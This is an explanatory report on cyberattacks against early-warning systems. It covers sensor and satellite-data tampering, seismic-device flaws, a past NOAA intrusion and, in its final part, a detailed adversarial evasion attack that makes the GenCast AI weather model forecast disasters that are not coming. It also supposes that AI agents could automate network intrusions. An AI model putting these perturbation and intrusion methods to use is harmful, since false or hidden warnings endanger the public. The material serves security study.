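# Cyberattacks on AI-Driven Early-Warning Systems and the False Alarms They Could Cause

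## How an automated warning is produced and where it can be corrupted

An early-warning system is a chain of instruments, computers and people that turns measurements of a hazard into a message telling those in its path to take cover or leave. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025) defines it as an infrastructure whose signals link an alerting authority with the population in danger. Governments and international bodies run such systems for storms, floods, wildfires, tsunamis and famine. Earthquake systems came late, with Mexico launching the first public one in 1991, according to WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026).

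Since 2025 several weather centres have put machine learning into the middle of this chain. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather, whereas older physics-based models compute forecasts from the equations that govern the atmosphere. The change has made forecasts faster and often more accurate, but it has also given adversaries a new component to manipulate. Corruption at any point between the instrument and the telephone, not only in the model, can cause a false alarm (a warning of an event that does not happen) or a missed event (a dangerous event that nobody was warned about).

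### Days for a hurricane, seconds for an earthquake

Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, shows the warning chain at its slowest. A week before the storm formed, an AI model from Google DeepMind indicated that a tropical cyclone could develop (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Isaias became a tropical storm on Tuesday 6 October and a hurricane on Wednesday night (WLRN, *Isaias strengthens into the first hurricane of the Atlantic season*, 2026). The northern Gulf Coast was under a hurricane warning that Wednesday (CBS News, *Isaias becomes first hurricane of 2026 Atlantic season, threatens northern Gulf Coast*, 2026). By Thursday, state authorities had ordered people out of the coastal zones around Destin (Geo News, *Isaias becomes Category 2 hurricane, takes aim at Gulf Coast*, 2026). The storm came ashore near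 Destin at 8:30 on Friday evening with winds of 105 mph (WGCU, *Isaias makes landfall near Destin, widespread impacts continue*, 2026). People on that coast had about two days between the warning and landfall.

The magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, in northern California, left no such margin. It began at 8:10 in the morning on 24 June 2026. ShakeAlert, the warning system that the US Geological Survey runs for California, Oregon and Washington, issued its first message 5.5 seconds later, according to its event summary (ShakeAlert, 2026). Systems of this kind detect earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. They can give warning because the fast P-waves, which do little damage, reach the nearest sensors before the more dangerous S-waves. S-waves travel roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they had covered nearly 20 kilometres by the time of the first message, and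 anyone closer than that felt them before any alert could arrive. Someone 100 kilometres away had a little over 20 seconds, minus the time the alert took to reach them.

The time available before a warning goes out determines who can catch an error. As Isaias approached, forecasters compared many models, updated their forecast several times a day and received measurements from aircraft flying into the storm. A manipulated forecast would have had to go undetected through these checks for days. In the earthquake, nobody had time to check anything before the message went out, and a false signal would have needed to last only a few seconds.

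### From the instrument to an estimate of the present

Weather services draw on land stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) point out in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data in a global forecast, and that different countries operate almost one hundred of them. An adversary could reach these measurements through an insider, the radio link or the ground station. A state could also falsify the output of its own satellite. Seismic networks use fewer kinds of instrument, mostly seismometers that send signals to regional processing centres. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts instead uses the motion sensors in ordinary phones.

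Automatic quality control then discards measurements that conflict with neighbouring measurements, earlier readings or the best available estimate. Engineers designed these checks to catch broken instruments and noise, so a falsified value that stays within the normal scatter will usually pass.

What remains goes into data assimilation, the step that combines the observations with a recent short-range forecast into one estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. The simplest case has a single temperature. Let the short-range forecast be x_b and the instrument's reading y. Assimilation looks for the value x that minimises

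(x − x_b)² / σ_b² + (y − x)² / σ_o²

where σ_b² is the variance of the background error (the usual gap between the short-range forecast and the truth) and σ_o² is the variance of the observation error. The solution is a weighted average:

x = x_b + K (y − x_b), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

If the forecast gives 20 °C, the thermometer reads 22 °C and both are equally reliable, K is one half and the estimate is 21 °C. An intruder who adds one degree to the reading therefore shifts the estimate by half a degree. Weather centres solve the same problem for grid points across the globe at once, so uncorrupted readings from nearby instruments further reduce the effect of the false one. But the next short-range forecast starts from the shifted estimate and carries some of the error forward.

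Earthquake warning uses signal analysis instead of assimilation. Within seconds, the software estimates where the earthquake began, how large it is and how strongly the ground will shake in each place. For the Willits earthquake, the location was accurate to within half a kilometre from the start, but the magnitude estimate rose from 5.7 to 6.1 before falling to 5.8. People in Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away, received an alert. In an interview for *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), the director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory blamed an initial estimate that was too high. In ShakeAlert's own log, however, the first estimate was only 0.1 magnitude units above the true value and the largest error came at 16.9 seconds, so the later revision probably did more to widen the alert area. An unintentional error of half a magnitude unit was enough to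 extend the alert into another state.

### Where AI makes the prediction

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 nations, has gone furthest in making AI routine. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has run operationally since February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces a set of forecasts for the same moment whose spread shows the uncertainty, has run since July 2025. ECMWF upgraded both in May 2026, and they run four times a day, forecasting up to 15 days ahead.

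In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed with AI forecasts in December 2025. A physics-based global forecast takes about two and a half hours on tens of thousands of processors, a NOAA engineer explained in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026). The AI version takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. NOAA also combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones in a 62-member ensemble. Up to early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had a smaller average hurricane track error than the official forecast and all other publicly available guidance, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

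*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most of these models depend on ECMWF's physics-based system for both the historical data they learn from and the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast starts. If a falsified observation gets through assimilation, an AI model and a physics-based model that start from the same estimate both receive it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Comparing them still has some value, because a manipulation tuned to one model need not affect the other. Researchers are also working on models that skip assimilation and predict directly from observations, which would remove one buffer between the instrument and the forecast. Pinnington (2026) presents ECMWF's version in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*.

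Elsewhere, AI plays a smaller or unclear role. Physics-based forecasting still underpins Britain's severe weather warnings, and Google's newest weather model is used there only for experiments, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*. For floods, Shaik and colleagues list machine learning among the methods of the Global Flood Awareness System, a European service that forecasts up to 30 days ahead. But they cite a 2016 article, which is weak evidence of how much of today's flood forecast a learned model produces. Seismologists have trained neural networks to separate earthquake waves from other vibrations. However, CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* describes only detection, a rapid calculation and delivery for the Willits alert, so it would be wrong to assume that a learned model set it off.

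### Threshold, decision and delivery

A prediction becomes a warning when it crosses a threshold and a person or an automated system acts on it. For hurricanes in the United States, a specialist at the National Hurricane Center does this. One of the center's science officers explained in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) that the center brought AI models into its operations in 2025 as guidance alongside its other tools. In a discussion published for Tropical Storm Iselle in August 2026, for example, the center put the official track near the middle of the available models, closest to DeepMind's and to a corrected blend of several others. The center's operations chief told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so the specialists have to judge which ones fit the storm. Other people decide whether to evacuate. Before Isaias,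 the emergency manager of Mobile County, Alabama, told reporters that he wanted residents off the roads by noon on Friday, as Scripps News' *Isaias defies wind shear, intensifies into Atlantic season's first hurricane* (2026) reported. Forecasters then expected landfall near Mobile Bay, but the storm went to Destin, further east, which shows that warnings can go to the wrong place even when nobody has tampered with the forecast and people are in charge.

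Officials set the thresholds for earthquake alerts in advance, and software applies them. According to the State of California's *California Earthquake Early Warning*, the MyShake app sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher to places where the system expects at least weak shaking, while wireless emergency alerts, which reach phones without an app, require at least magnitude 5.0 and light shaking. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KRCB that the app's lower threshold gives people near the epicentre more time to react, but also alerts people further away who will feel nothing.

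Delivering the warning is a separate step. ShakeAlert passes its results to the app, the federal alert system and the phone makers, each of which has its own rules. This may be why the counts for Willits differ so widely. The California Governor's Office (2026) reported that more than a million Californians had advance notice, while a Geological Survey scientist quoted by WTOP News put the figure across all systems at over four million. An intruder who controls this step can send a warning without faking a measurement or a forecast, as hijackers of alert platforms have already done.

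The public is the last link in the warning chain. In Caracas, a writer ran outside because of an Android alert and felt the ground move only afterwards. The alert was useful because he acted on it, but he could not have told a forged alert from a real one in the time he had.

### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper written for an EU programme, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) classify attacks on AI models by when they occur. An evasion attack alters the data that a trained model receives, so that it predicts wrongly. Data poisoning alters the data from which a model learns, for instance so that it learns to detect extreme weather where there is none. Mahendran and colleagues consider poisoning less practical than evasion in weather forecasting, because the training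 data are mostly well-documented historical records in which changes would be easy to notice.

In an evasion attack, the attacker adjusts the model's input step by step until the forecast shows what he wants. This resembles training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error on known examples, but the attacker leaves the weights unchanged. He can best work out which adjustments to make with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's structure and weights. With grey-box access he has only partial knowledge, such as the training method, and with black-box access he sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

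An attacker could realistically have white-box access, because ECMWF publishes the weights of its operational AI models for anyone to download. Imgrund and colleagues relied on such openness to make GenCast, a Google model, forecast extreme events that were not coming. Physics-based models are in principle vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation, but Mahendran and colleagues judge that finding a suitable perturbation (a small, deliberate change to the input) would take too much time and too many resources to be feasible. They also report no known attack on an AI weather model outside theoretical work.

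### What an attacker may want

The most obvious aim is panic, and an attacker who wants only that would probably target the alert channel, where one message is enough to cause it. Discrediting the warning service takes more patience, since people have to remember earlier alarms that came to nothing. According to Mahendran and colleagues, even the possibility of manipulation can damage trust in the forecasts.

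An attacker seeking to profit in the markets does not need to cause a public alarm. Weather forecasts move prices in agriculture, energy and commodities, so someone who knows that a regional wind forecast is slightly wrong could make money from it. Such an attacker would want to keep the error too small to trip a threshold or prompt a forecaster to check it.

The most serious aim is to hide a real event so that people stay where they are. This is harder once a hurricane has formed, because satellite images and aircraft observations would give people reason to question a calm forecast. An attacker would have a better chance in the days before a storm forms, when a model's output can be the main sign that it is coming, as with Isaias. Imgrund and colleagues think that this kind of manipulation is beyond ordinary cybercriminals but within reach of states.

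### How many alarms are true

Warning services produce false alarms without any help. Suppose that a dangerous event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on any given day. A detector recognises 95% of such events, and on harmless days it wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time. Over 100,000 days the expected counts are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event occurs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
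| No event | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All days | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or 8.7%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless days that set off an alarm, is 1%, while the false alarm ratio, the share of all warnings that turn out to be false, is 91%. A service could therefore truthfully advertise the 1% even though more than nine in ten of its warnings were false. This happens because harmless days outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Detecting every event would raise the share of true alarms only to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with the detection rate unchanged, would raise it to 49%.

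This calculation best fits systems in which software monitors mostly uneventful data around the clock. A hurricane specialist, by contrast, decides about a storm that already exists, when the chance of the event is far higher than 1 in 1,000, so a smaller share of warnings is false.

The detector in the table raises about four alarms a year, and roughly one every three years is true. If an attacker causes one extra false alarm a year, the share of true alarms falls from 9% to 7%, a change that nobody would notice. The improved detector, with its false positive rate of 0.1%, raises only about two alarms every three years, so the same attack cuts the share from 49% to 20%. The attack therefore does more damage to trust in the more precise detector, but investigators also have a better chance of detecting it, because a false alarm is unusual enough to be worth explaining, whereas with the less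 precise detector it would be mixed in with three or four ordinary false alarms a year.

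## Tampering with sensors and the data they send

An attacker can falsify a measurement at the instrument, on the link that carries its data, at the ground station that receives a satellite's signal, or in the data centre that collects readings from many sources. Some of these attacks require more skill than others, but they differ most in how many measurements the attacker can alter, which largely determines whether a false reading can lead to a false warning.

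### At the instrument

A suspected case of sensor tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris may have required no computing, and some weather enthusiasts suspected that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer. At about seven in the evening on 6 April 2026, the airport's official temperature jumped by 4 °C. On the evening of 15 April it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Each jump set the day's maximum temperature, on which users of the betting site Polymarket had staked roughly $1.4 million over the two days. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that successful bets on 22 °C paid $14,000 on the first evening and $20,000 on the second. The national weather service, Météo-France,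 filed a police complaint for tampering with an automated data processing system, but nobody had confirmed a cause by 23 April.

The humidity reading fell abruptly during the second jump. Air that warms by 5 °C without gaining moisture loses about a quarter of its relative humidity, so the drop fits someone heating the instrument better than someone editing the temperature in a computer.

Amateurs and outside experts quickly noticed the jumps, including Ruben Hallali, the head of a weather risk company, who had set his phone to alert him to extreme swings. In The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, he described "an isolated jump, at one single station". But Météo-France's automatic checks did not keep the suspect values out of the published record in time to prevent the payouts, and they counted as the day's maximum. To cause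 a false weather warning, someone would have to change a forecast, which depends on many instruments, whereas a gambler had to change only one published number.

### Seismic stations on the internet

Many seismic stations send their readings over the internet, so an intruder does not have to be near the instrument. After a security incident at one of their own stations, Michael Samios and colleagues at the National Observatory of Athens attacked their equipment to find its weaknesses, and published the results in *Seismological Research Letters* in 2021. They tested seismographs, accelerographs (which record strong shaking) and GNSS receivers, which use satellite positioning to measure ground movement. The Seismological Society of America's *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (2021) lists the main problems as unencrypted data, weak login checks and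 insecure factory settings. The team overloaded devices until they became unavailable, and intercepted readings on their way to the network. Samios noted that such flaws normally appear in internet devices costing $50 or less, but that instruments costing many times more had them too.

The team obtained valid usernames for the seismographs and accelerographs, but got both a username and a password only for the GNSS receiver, according to Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021). With a full login, an attacker could change the time stamps on the data or the name of the station. Software uses the time stamps to locate an earthquake by comparing when its waves reach several stations. P-waves travel at about six kilometres a second near the surface, so a clock that is wrong by one second shifts the earthquake's estimated distance from that station by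 about six kilometres.

The published tests showed that an outsider could read seismic data in transit. In a follow-up laboratory experiment not included in the paper, the team also altered the waveforms in transit. Samios said that this could create or conceal alarms in an early-warning system. That is plausible, but the team did not report that their changes had caused any warning system to raise or miss an alarm. Not every seismic network has this weakness. Route Fifty noted that the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban sends its seismic data through encrypted connections. Encryption makes this kind of alteration very difficult.

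CISA's *Güralp Systems FMUS Series and MIN Series Devices (Update A)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a more basic flaw. Güralp is a British maker of seismic instruments with customers worldwide. All versions of its FMUS monitoring devices and MIN digitisers accepted commands over the network without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach one could change its settings, manipulate its data or reset it to factory settings. CISA rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Güralp did not respond when the agency tried to coordinate a solution, so CISA could only advise owners to contact the company, keep the devices off the public internet and place them behind firewalls. The agency knew of no attack that had used the flaw when it revised the advisory in August 2025.

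The 9.3 score measures the danger to the device, not to the public. CISA gave the highest rating to the possible effects on the instrument itself and recorded no effect on other systems that depend on it. That assumption understates the risk for a station that feeds an earthquake warning system, but the actual effect depends on how much the network relies on that station.

### Why one instrument seldom suffices

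A weather centre first compares each reading with its short-range forecast. If the forecast and a thermometer each have a typical error of 1 °C, for example, the typical difference between them is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 °C. If the centre discards readings that differ from the forecast by more than three times this amount, the limit is 4.2 °C. This check would catch a false jump of 5 °C, like the one suspected in Paris, but not a false reading 2 °C too high.

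The reading that passes then has to compete with others. In the notation of the previous section, if n equally reliable instruments measure the same temperature, each reading has the weight

w = σ_b² / (σ_o² + n σ_b²)

in the final estimate. With equal forecast and instrument errors this comes to 1/(n + 1). A single thermometer that reads 2 °C too high shifts the estimate by 1 °C, but if nine honest thermometers stand nearby, the shift is only 0.18 °C. If the next set of readings is honest, and the forecast has carried the error forward unchanged, only an eleventh of it remains, less than 0.02 °C.

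An attacker can defeat this protection in two ways. The first is to raise all ten readings by 2 °C, which moves the estimate by 1.8 °C. Comparing neighbouring stations does not reveal the change because they still agree. The second is to choose small errors that the forecast will amplify, which requires using a model to compute them. Ordinary quality control therefore catches a sudden jump or a single contradictory station more easily than small errors that agree with one another, and it works less well in remote areas, where a station may have no neighbours.

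Earthquake warning systems have no time for such averaging, but their software commonly waits until several stations have detected the same waves. To fake a convincing earthquake, an attacker would therefore have to forge signals at several stations, with delays between them that match waves spreading from one point. Such safeguards can still fail, as ShakeAlert's false alert for Nevada in 2025 showed.

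A device that anyone can reset is more useful for delaying a real warning than for faking one, because a delay is easier to cause. If the intruder disables a station near the epicentre and the system has to wait for one 20 kilometres further away, the P-waves take about 3.3 seconds longer to reach the second station. The slower S-waves travel nearly 12 kilometres in that time, so the area that gets no warning before the shaking extends that much further in every direction.

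### Satellites as an entry point

An attacker who controls a satellite's data can alter many measurements at once. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 US, 14 European and three Chinese satellites among those that supply data for global forecasts, and list India, Japan and Taiwan among the other operators. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and observes the same region continuously, while a polar-orbiting satellite passes near both poles as the Earth turns beneath it and scans the whole surface about every 12 hours. An attacker who controls a polar-orbiting satellite's data can therefore change readings both over the target area and in the distant regions where its weather for the coming days is developing.

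Polar-orbiting satellites supply most of the data in a global forecast, but a single satellite contributes only about 1% of the satellite data on average. That gives an attacker little power to overrule the other sources, but it may be enough for an attack that needs only small errors in many places. Imgrund and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by altering the finished estimate of the atmosphere. They did not pass falsified satellite readings through a weather centre's quality control and assimilation, so it is still unclear how much of a manipulation would survive those steps.

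Attackers can insert false data through the radio link between a satellite and the ground. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) examines this threat to FIRMS, a NASA service that maps active fires and notifies users in more than 160 countries. Some of its data comes from Terra and Aqua, two satellites that broadcast without encryption so that scientists can set up their own receivers. In an attack called overshadowing, the attacker transmits a stronger signal than the satellite's, and the receiver decodes the false signal instead. FIRMS identifies fires from hot spots in infrared readings. *Firefly* shows that an attacker who controls those readings can make fires appear anywhere in the resulting data, and could also hide real ones. The paper also reports flaws in the ground station's software, which accepts whatever data arrives from the antenna, so malformed data could crash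 it and interrupt the service.

Salkield and colleagues did not test a particular transmitter, so their work is stronger evidence that the processing software would accept false data than that an attacker could reliably get a signal into NASA's antenna. An attacker would need to be near the receiver or have a suitable directional antenna, and a transmitter close to a ground station is easier to trace than an intruder on the internet. NASA also receives data from these satellites through relay satellites, and 168 other stations can pick up the direct broadcast. If two stations received the same pass, comparing their copies could expose a forgery.

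The weakness extends well beyond fire detection. Salkield and colleagues list American, European, Chinese, Russian and Indian satellites that transmit without encryption, including several that serve weather forecasting. A Korean weather satellite does encrypt its data, but its keys have leaked. Operators cannot add the missing protection to a satellite already in orbit, and many satellites work for decades. Newer satellites can have the problem too. NOAA's JPSS-2, launched in 2022, has no way to prove that a signal comes from it. The equipment needed to authenticate signals uses power, costs money and has to survive in space.

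Protecting the radio link does not help if the operator or a member of its staff supplies false data. A government that controls a satellite also controls its signing keys, so a valid signature would prove only that the false readings came from the right source. Imgrund and colleagues raise this possibility without citing a case. A state that tried it would risk exposure, because other countries' satellites observe the same places and could reveal a persistent difference. Attackers could also tamper with data through private suppliers. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that forecasters increasingly depend on independent sources of data, some of which may be less secure than government systems, but neither of the real intrusions they cite began at such a supplier.

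### Intrusions at weather agencies

In September 2014 an intruder broke into the NOAA division that handles satellite data, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program* (2016). The intruder got in through a web application that only NOAA staff used but that anyone on the internet could reach. Testers had found it vulnerable in February 2013, but the division had not fixed it. The intruder compromised three systems and used stolen passwords to enter three more. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a card or a token, would have made those passwords much less useful. Government rules had required this for the most critical systems since 2006, but NOAA had not fully introduced it.

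One of the six systems was the Environmental Satellite Processing Center, which distributes satellite data to the National Weather Service, military forecasters and weather centres abroad. It would be an attractive target for an attacker who wanted to falsify many measurements at once. This intruder took usernames, passwords, system configuration details and NOAA's own records of its investigation. The auditors reported no altered observations, but the full impact remained unknown because missing logs and the intruder's use of encryption prevented NOAA from establishing everything that had left its systems.

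The ground systems that control the satellites were also exposed, although they are not among the six. Two months before the break-in, the same auditors had published the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Significant Security Deficiencies in NOAA's Information Systems Create Risks* (2014). They found that the ground system for NOAA's polar-orbiting satellites shared a network with an Air Force system and that the two were virtually one system. The Air Force system was connected to another NOAA system, which was connected to the internet. This created an indirect path from the internet to the satellites' ground system, though the auditors did not report that anyone had used it. From 2006 to 2010, the Air Force and NOAA disputed who was responsible for the Air Force system's security, and neither assessed it.

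The measurable damage in 2014 came from NOAA's response. On 20 October someone defaced one of the division's websites in an unrelated attack, and NOAA disconnected the affected systems from the internet, including the satellite processing centre. Before reconnecting it, staff had to review the firewall, which had accumulated more than 16,000 rules over ten years. They reviewed only the roughly 3,100 rules that governed internet access, and later reduced those to 154. Distribution resumed on 22 October, but the division never recovered the satellite data from the interruption.

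US forecasters announced at the time that their models lacked a full satellite feed, according to Dark Reading, a security news site. NOAA publicly mentioned only "unscheduled maintenance". After the break-in became known, a spokesman said that the forecasts had been accurate, according to PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system*. The auditors were less certain, because the forecasting centre had been unable to determine how the gap affected its models. An intruder may thus degrade forecasts without understanding meteorology, by causing an agency to disconnect its own systems.

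The intruder's identity is less certain than the headlines suggested. Dark Reading pointed out that the attribution to China rested on a congressman's second-hand account. Nextgov's *Another U.S. Satellite Hack Traced to China* (2014) describes an earlier case in which someone stole NOAA satellite data from a contractor's personal computer in 2013. NOAA could not investigate because the contractor's employee refused to hand over the computer. Such theft does not alter the original measurements, so it is poor evidence for the threat of false forecasts, but it shows how far an agency's data can spread beyond its control.

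AI agents probably lower the skill needed for some of these attacks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 on agents able to carry out network intrusions. Such an agent could automate most of the steps in the NOAA break-in, including finding an exposed application, exploiting a flaw and trying stolen passwords on other systems. An agent would help less with attacking a single seismic device that requires no login, because that already takes little skill. But it could find many such devices and alter them together, as forging an earthquake would require. It could not heat a thermometer or bring a transmitter within range of a ground station. More people may therefore be able to break into a data centre, but to produce a particular false forecast they would still have to work out which readings to change and by how much.

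## Making an AI weather model forecast a disaster that is not coming

An attacker needs a model of the atmosphere to work out which values to change and by how much. Imgrund and colleagues did this calculation for Google's GenCast and presented it in October 2025 at CCS, a leading computer security conference. They made GenCast forecast violent winds, extreme heat and downpours over cities where none were coming, and made it miss three real disasters. They used only past weather data on their own server, so no weather service received a false observation.

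### How GenCast produces a forecast

GenCast represents the atmosphere as a grid of points covering the globe. The attack used a resolution of one degree of latitude and longitude, which gives 65,160 points. Each point has values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables, many of them at several heights, for a total of more than five million numbers. The model predicts the state of the grid 12 hours ahead from its present state and its state 12 hours earlier. To forecast further ahead, it repeats this step using its own prediction as the new present state, so a two-day forecast takes four steps.

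GenCast is a diffusion model, a type of AI best known for generating images. Its developers trained it to recover weather states that they had covered with random noise. In each round of a forecast, it starts with pure random noise and gradually removes it over 40 steps. At every step it also receives the two known states, which steer the result towards weather that could follow from them.

Each run starts from different noise and so produces a different forecast. Forecasters benefit from this because they can combine many runs into an ensemble. It also makes an attack harder, because a change to the input that produces a storm with one draw of noise may not produce one with the next, and the attacker cannot influence which draw the weather centre gets.

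The attacker also has to find out how the forecast responds to each of the millions of input values. The usual method works backwards through every computation the model made to produce a gradient, which lists how much the outcome would change if each input value rose slightly. For a two-day forecast, this means going back through 4 × 40 = 160 passes of a large neural network, which takes too much computing power to be practical.

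Earlier attacks on diffusion models got around this by picking a single noise level and removing all the noise in one step. AdvDM does this to protect artists by making their pictures useless for imitation, and DP-Attacker does it to disrupt robots controlled by a diffusion model. A single noise level approximates GenCast poorly, because an altered input can change the forecast substantially at high noise levels but only slightly at low ones. Imgrund and colleagues therefore divided the range of noise levels into sections, drew one level from each and removed the noise in that many steps. They used two sections, so a two-day forecast took eight passes instead of 160. They repeated this 50 times with fresh noise, adjusting the input slightly each time, so that the final change worked for many random draws of noise.

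This approximation accounts for much of the attack's strength. When the team went back to a single noise level in a sample of 200 attacks, the forecast moved 59% as far for wind, 72% as far for temperature and 34% as far for rain. When they also removed their improvements to the adjustment steps, the figure for rain fell to 18%.

### The optimisation problem

Written out, the attacker's task is to

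minimise A( f(X_t + δ_t, X_{t−1} + δ_{t−1}, j, n) ) over δ_t and δ_{t−1},

subject to μ_v = 0 and σ_v ≤ ε for every variable v.

X_t is the present state of the grid, and X_{t−1} is its state 12 hours earlier. The attacker adds the perturbations δ_t and δ_{t−1} to these states. The function f is the shortened forecasting procedure, which runs j 12-hour rounds with n noise levels in each. The adversarial loss, A, is a number that measures how far the resulting forecast is from the one the attacker wants.

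Calculating A starts with choosing a region and then a quantity within it. In one of the paper's examples, a gale over London, the region runs from 51° to 52° north and from 1° west to 1° east, which covers six points on a one-degree grid. The wind speed at each point is √(u² + v²), where u is the eastward component and v the northward. A is the negative of the lowest of the six speeds, so minimizing A raises the weakest wind in the region, and the gale has to cover all six points. Other choices of region and quantity can remove rain or cool a heat wave in the forecast.

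The second line of the problem keeps the perturbation hard to notice. For each variable, μ_v is the average change across the globe. Setting it to zero forces the attacker to balance increases with decreases elsewhere, so he cannot warm the whole planet. The standard deviation σ_v is the typical size of the changes, and ε is the limit the attacker sets on it. After each adjustment, the procedure subtracts the average and, if the changes are still too large, shrinks them all in proportion. For example, if the typical change is 0.10 and the limit is 0.07, it multiplies every change by 0.7.

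Both limits apply to the globe as a whole, not to individual points. An attacker who used the entire allowance on 1% of the grid, about 650 points, could change each of them by ten times ε. Checking the global average would not reveal such a perturbation, but a local comparison might.

Small changes can have large effects because the attacker coordinates them. As long as the changes are small, their combined effect on the target is roughly a sum

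g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_Nδ_N,

where δ_i is the change at point i and g_i, taken from the gradient, is the sensitivity of the forecast to that change. If the δ_i are random errors, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An attacker gives each δ_i the sign that pushes the forecast his way, and makes it larger where the forecast is more sensitive. The best choice has √N times the effect of typical random errors of the same size. For one variable on 65,160 points, that is a factor of about 255. GenCast is not a simple sum and real errors are not independent from point to point, so the factor is only a guide. But it explains why a model can cope well with ordinary measurement noise and still fail under a much smaller disturbance that someone has designed.

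### What the 0.1% refers to

The attacker can change every value at every point in the two states, more than ten million in all, because the optimisation problem doesn't limit how many he may alter. The paper's abstract says the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", which a reader would take to mean fewer than one reading in a thousand, but the percentages in the results refer to an increase in noise.

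The text allows two readings of that increase, and they differ by a factor of nearly 30. The description of the experiments sets the limit at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, σ_b. If the short-range forecast is typically wrong by 1 °C, the perturbation would then be 0.0025 °C. In their discussion of detection, however, Imgrund and colleagues treat the perturbation as an independent error that adds to the existing noise through its variance:

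σ_total² = σ_b² + ε²

If the total noise may rise by a fraction p, the perturbation can be as large as

ε = σ_b √((1 + p)² − 1).

For p = 0.0025 this gives 0.071 σ_b, or 0.07 °C in the example.

The larger figure is almost certainly correct. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack in Japan and gave its limit as 0.07 "in normalized units, following the original implementation". They do not explain what the units are normalised by, so the match alone is not proof. The original detection results also fit only the larger figure. DP-Attacker needed a noise increase of less than 0.25% on average to produce extreme heat, and a statistical test flagged 46% of those attacks. If the smaller figure were right, a 0.25% attack would have raised the variance by 0.0006%. That is about a hundredth of the chance scatter in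 a variance estimated from five million values, so no test could have detected it nearly half the time.

By this conversion, a 0.05% increase in noise corresponds to a typical change of 0.032 σ_b, and a 0.08% increase to 0.040 σ_b. If the background error is 1 °C, these changes are about 0.03 and 0.04 °C, far less than a household thermometer can show. The attack therefore alters more values than the abstract suggests, but each change is tiny.

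### False extremes over 100 cities

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Suez, Leipzig, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. They gave each place a random date in 2022 and altered the input dated two days earlier. They targeted wind, temperature and rain separately, with several noise limits between 0.02% and 0.25% for each, making 1,500 attacks in total. They ran GenCast five times and used the median change so that one unusual run would not count as a success.

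Their definition of extreme weather comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from which GenCast also learned. For each place they calculated what is normal for the time of year and found the largest departure from it in every year on record. They took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima and averaged it over the globe. Ueyama and colleagues use the same definition, and their threshold for rain works out at about 67 mm in 12 hours above the normal amount. The results were as follows:

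| Target | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The attack added 111 km/h of wind to GenCast's forecast. A Category 1 hurricane begins at 119 km/h, and the unaltered forecast for most places already includes some wind, so GenCast was in effect predicting a hurricane. Neither of the older attacks reached the threshold for wind or rain within the 0.25% limit.

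The largest changes would be the least useful to an attacker because any forecaster would suspect a fault. Adding 24.6 °C to a July afternoon in Leipzig, for example, gives about 50 °C. A heat wave like those the city has seen before would be more believable and take less noise. Targets near the equator needed somewhat less noise than those further away, but even the hardest stayed within the limit. The team suspects that the difference is related to the grid, whose points lie closer together towards the poles.

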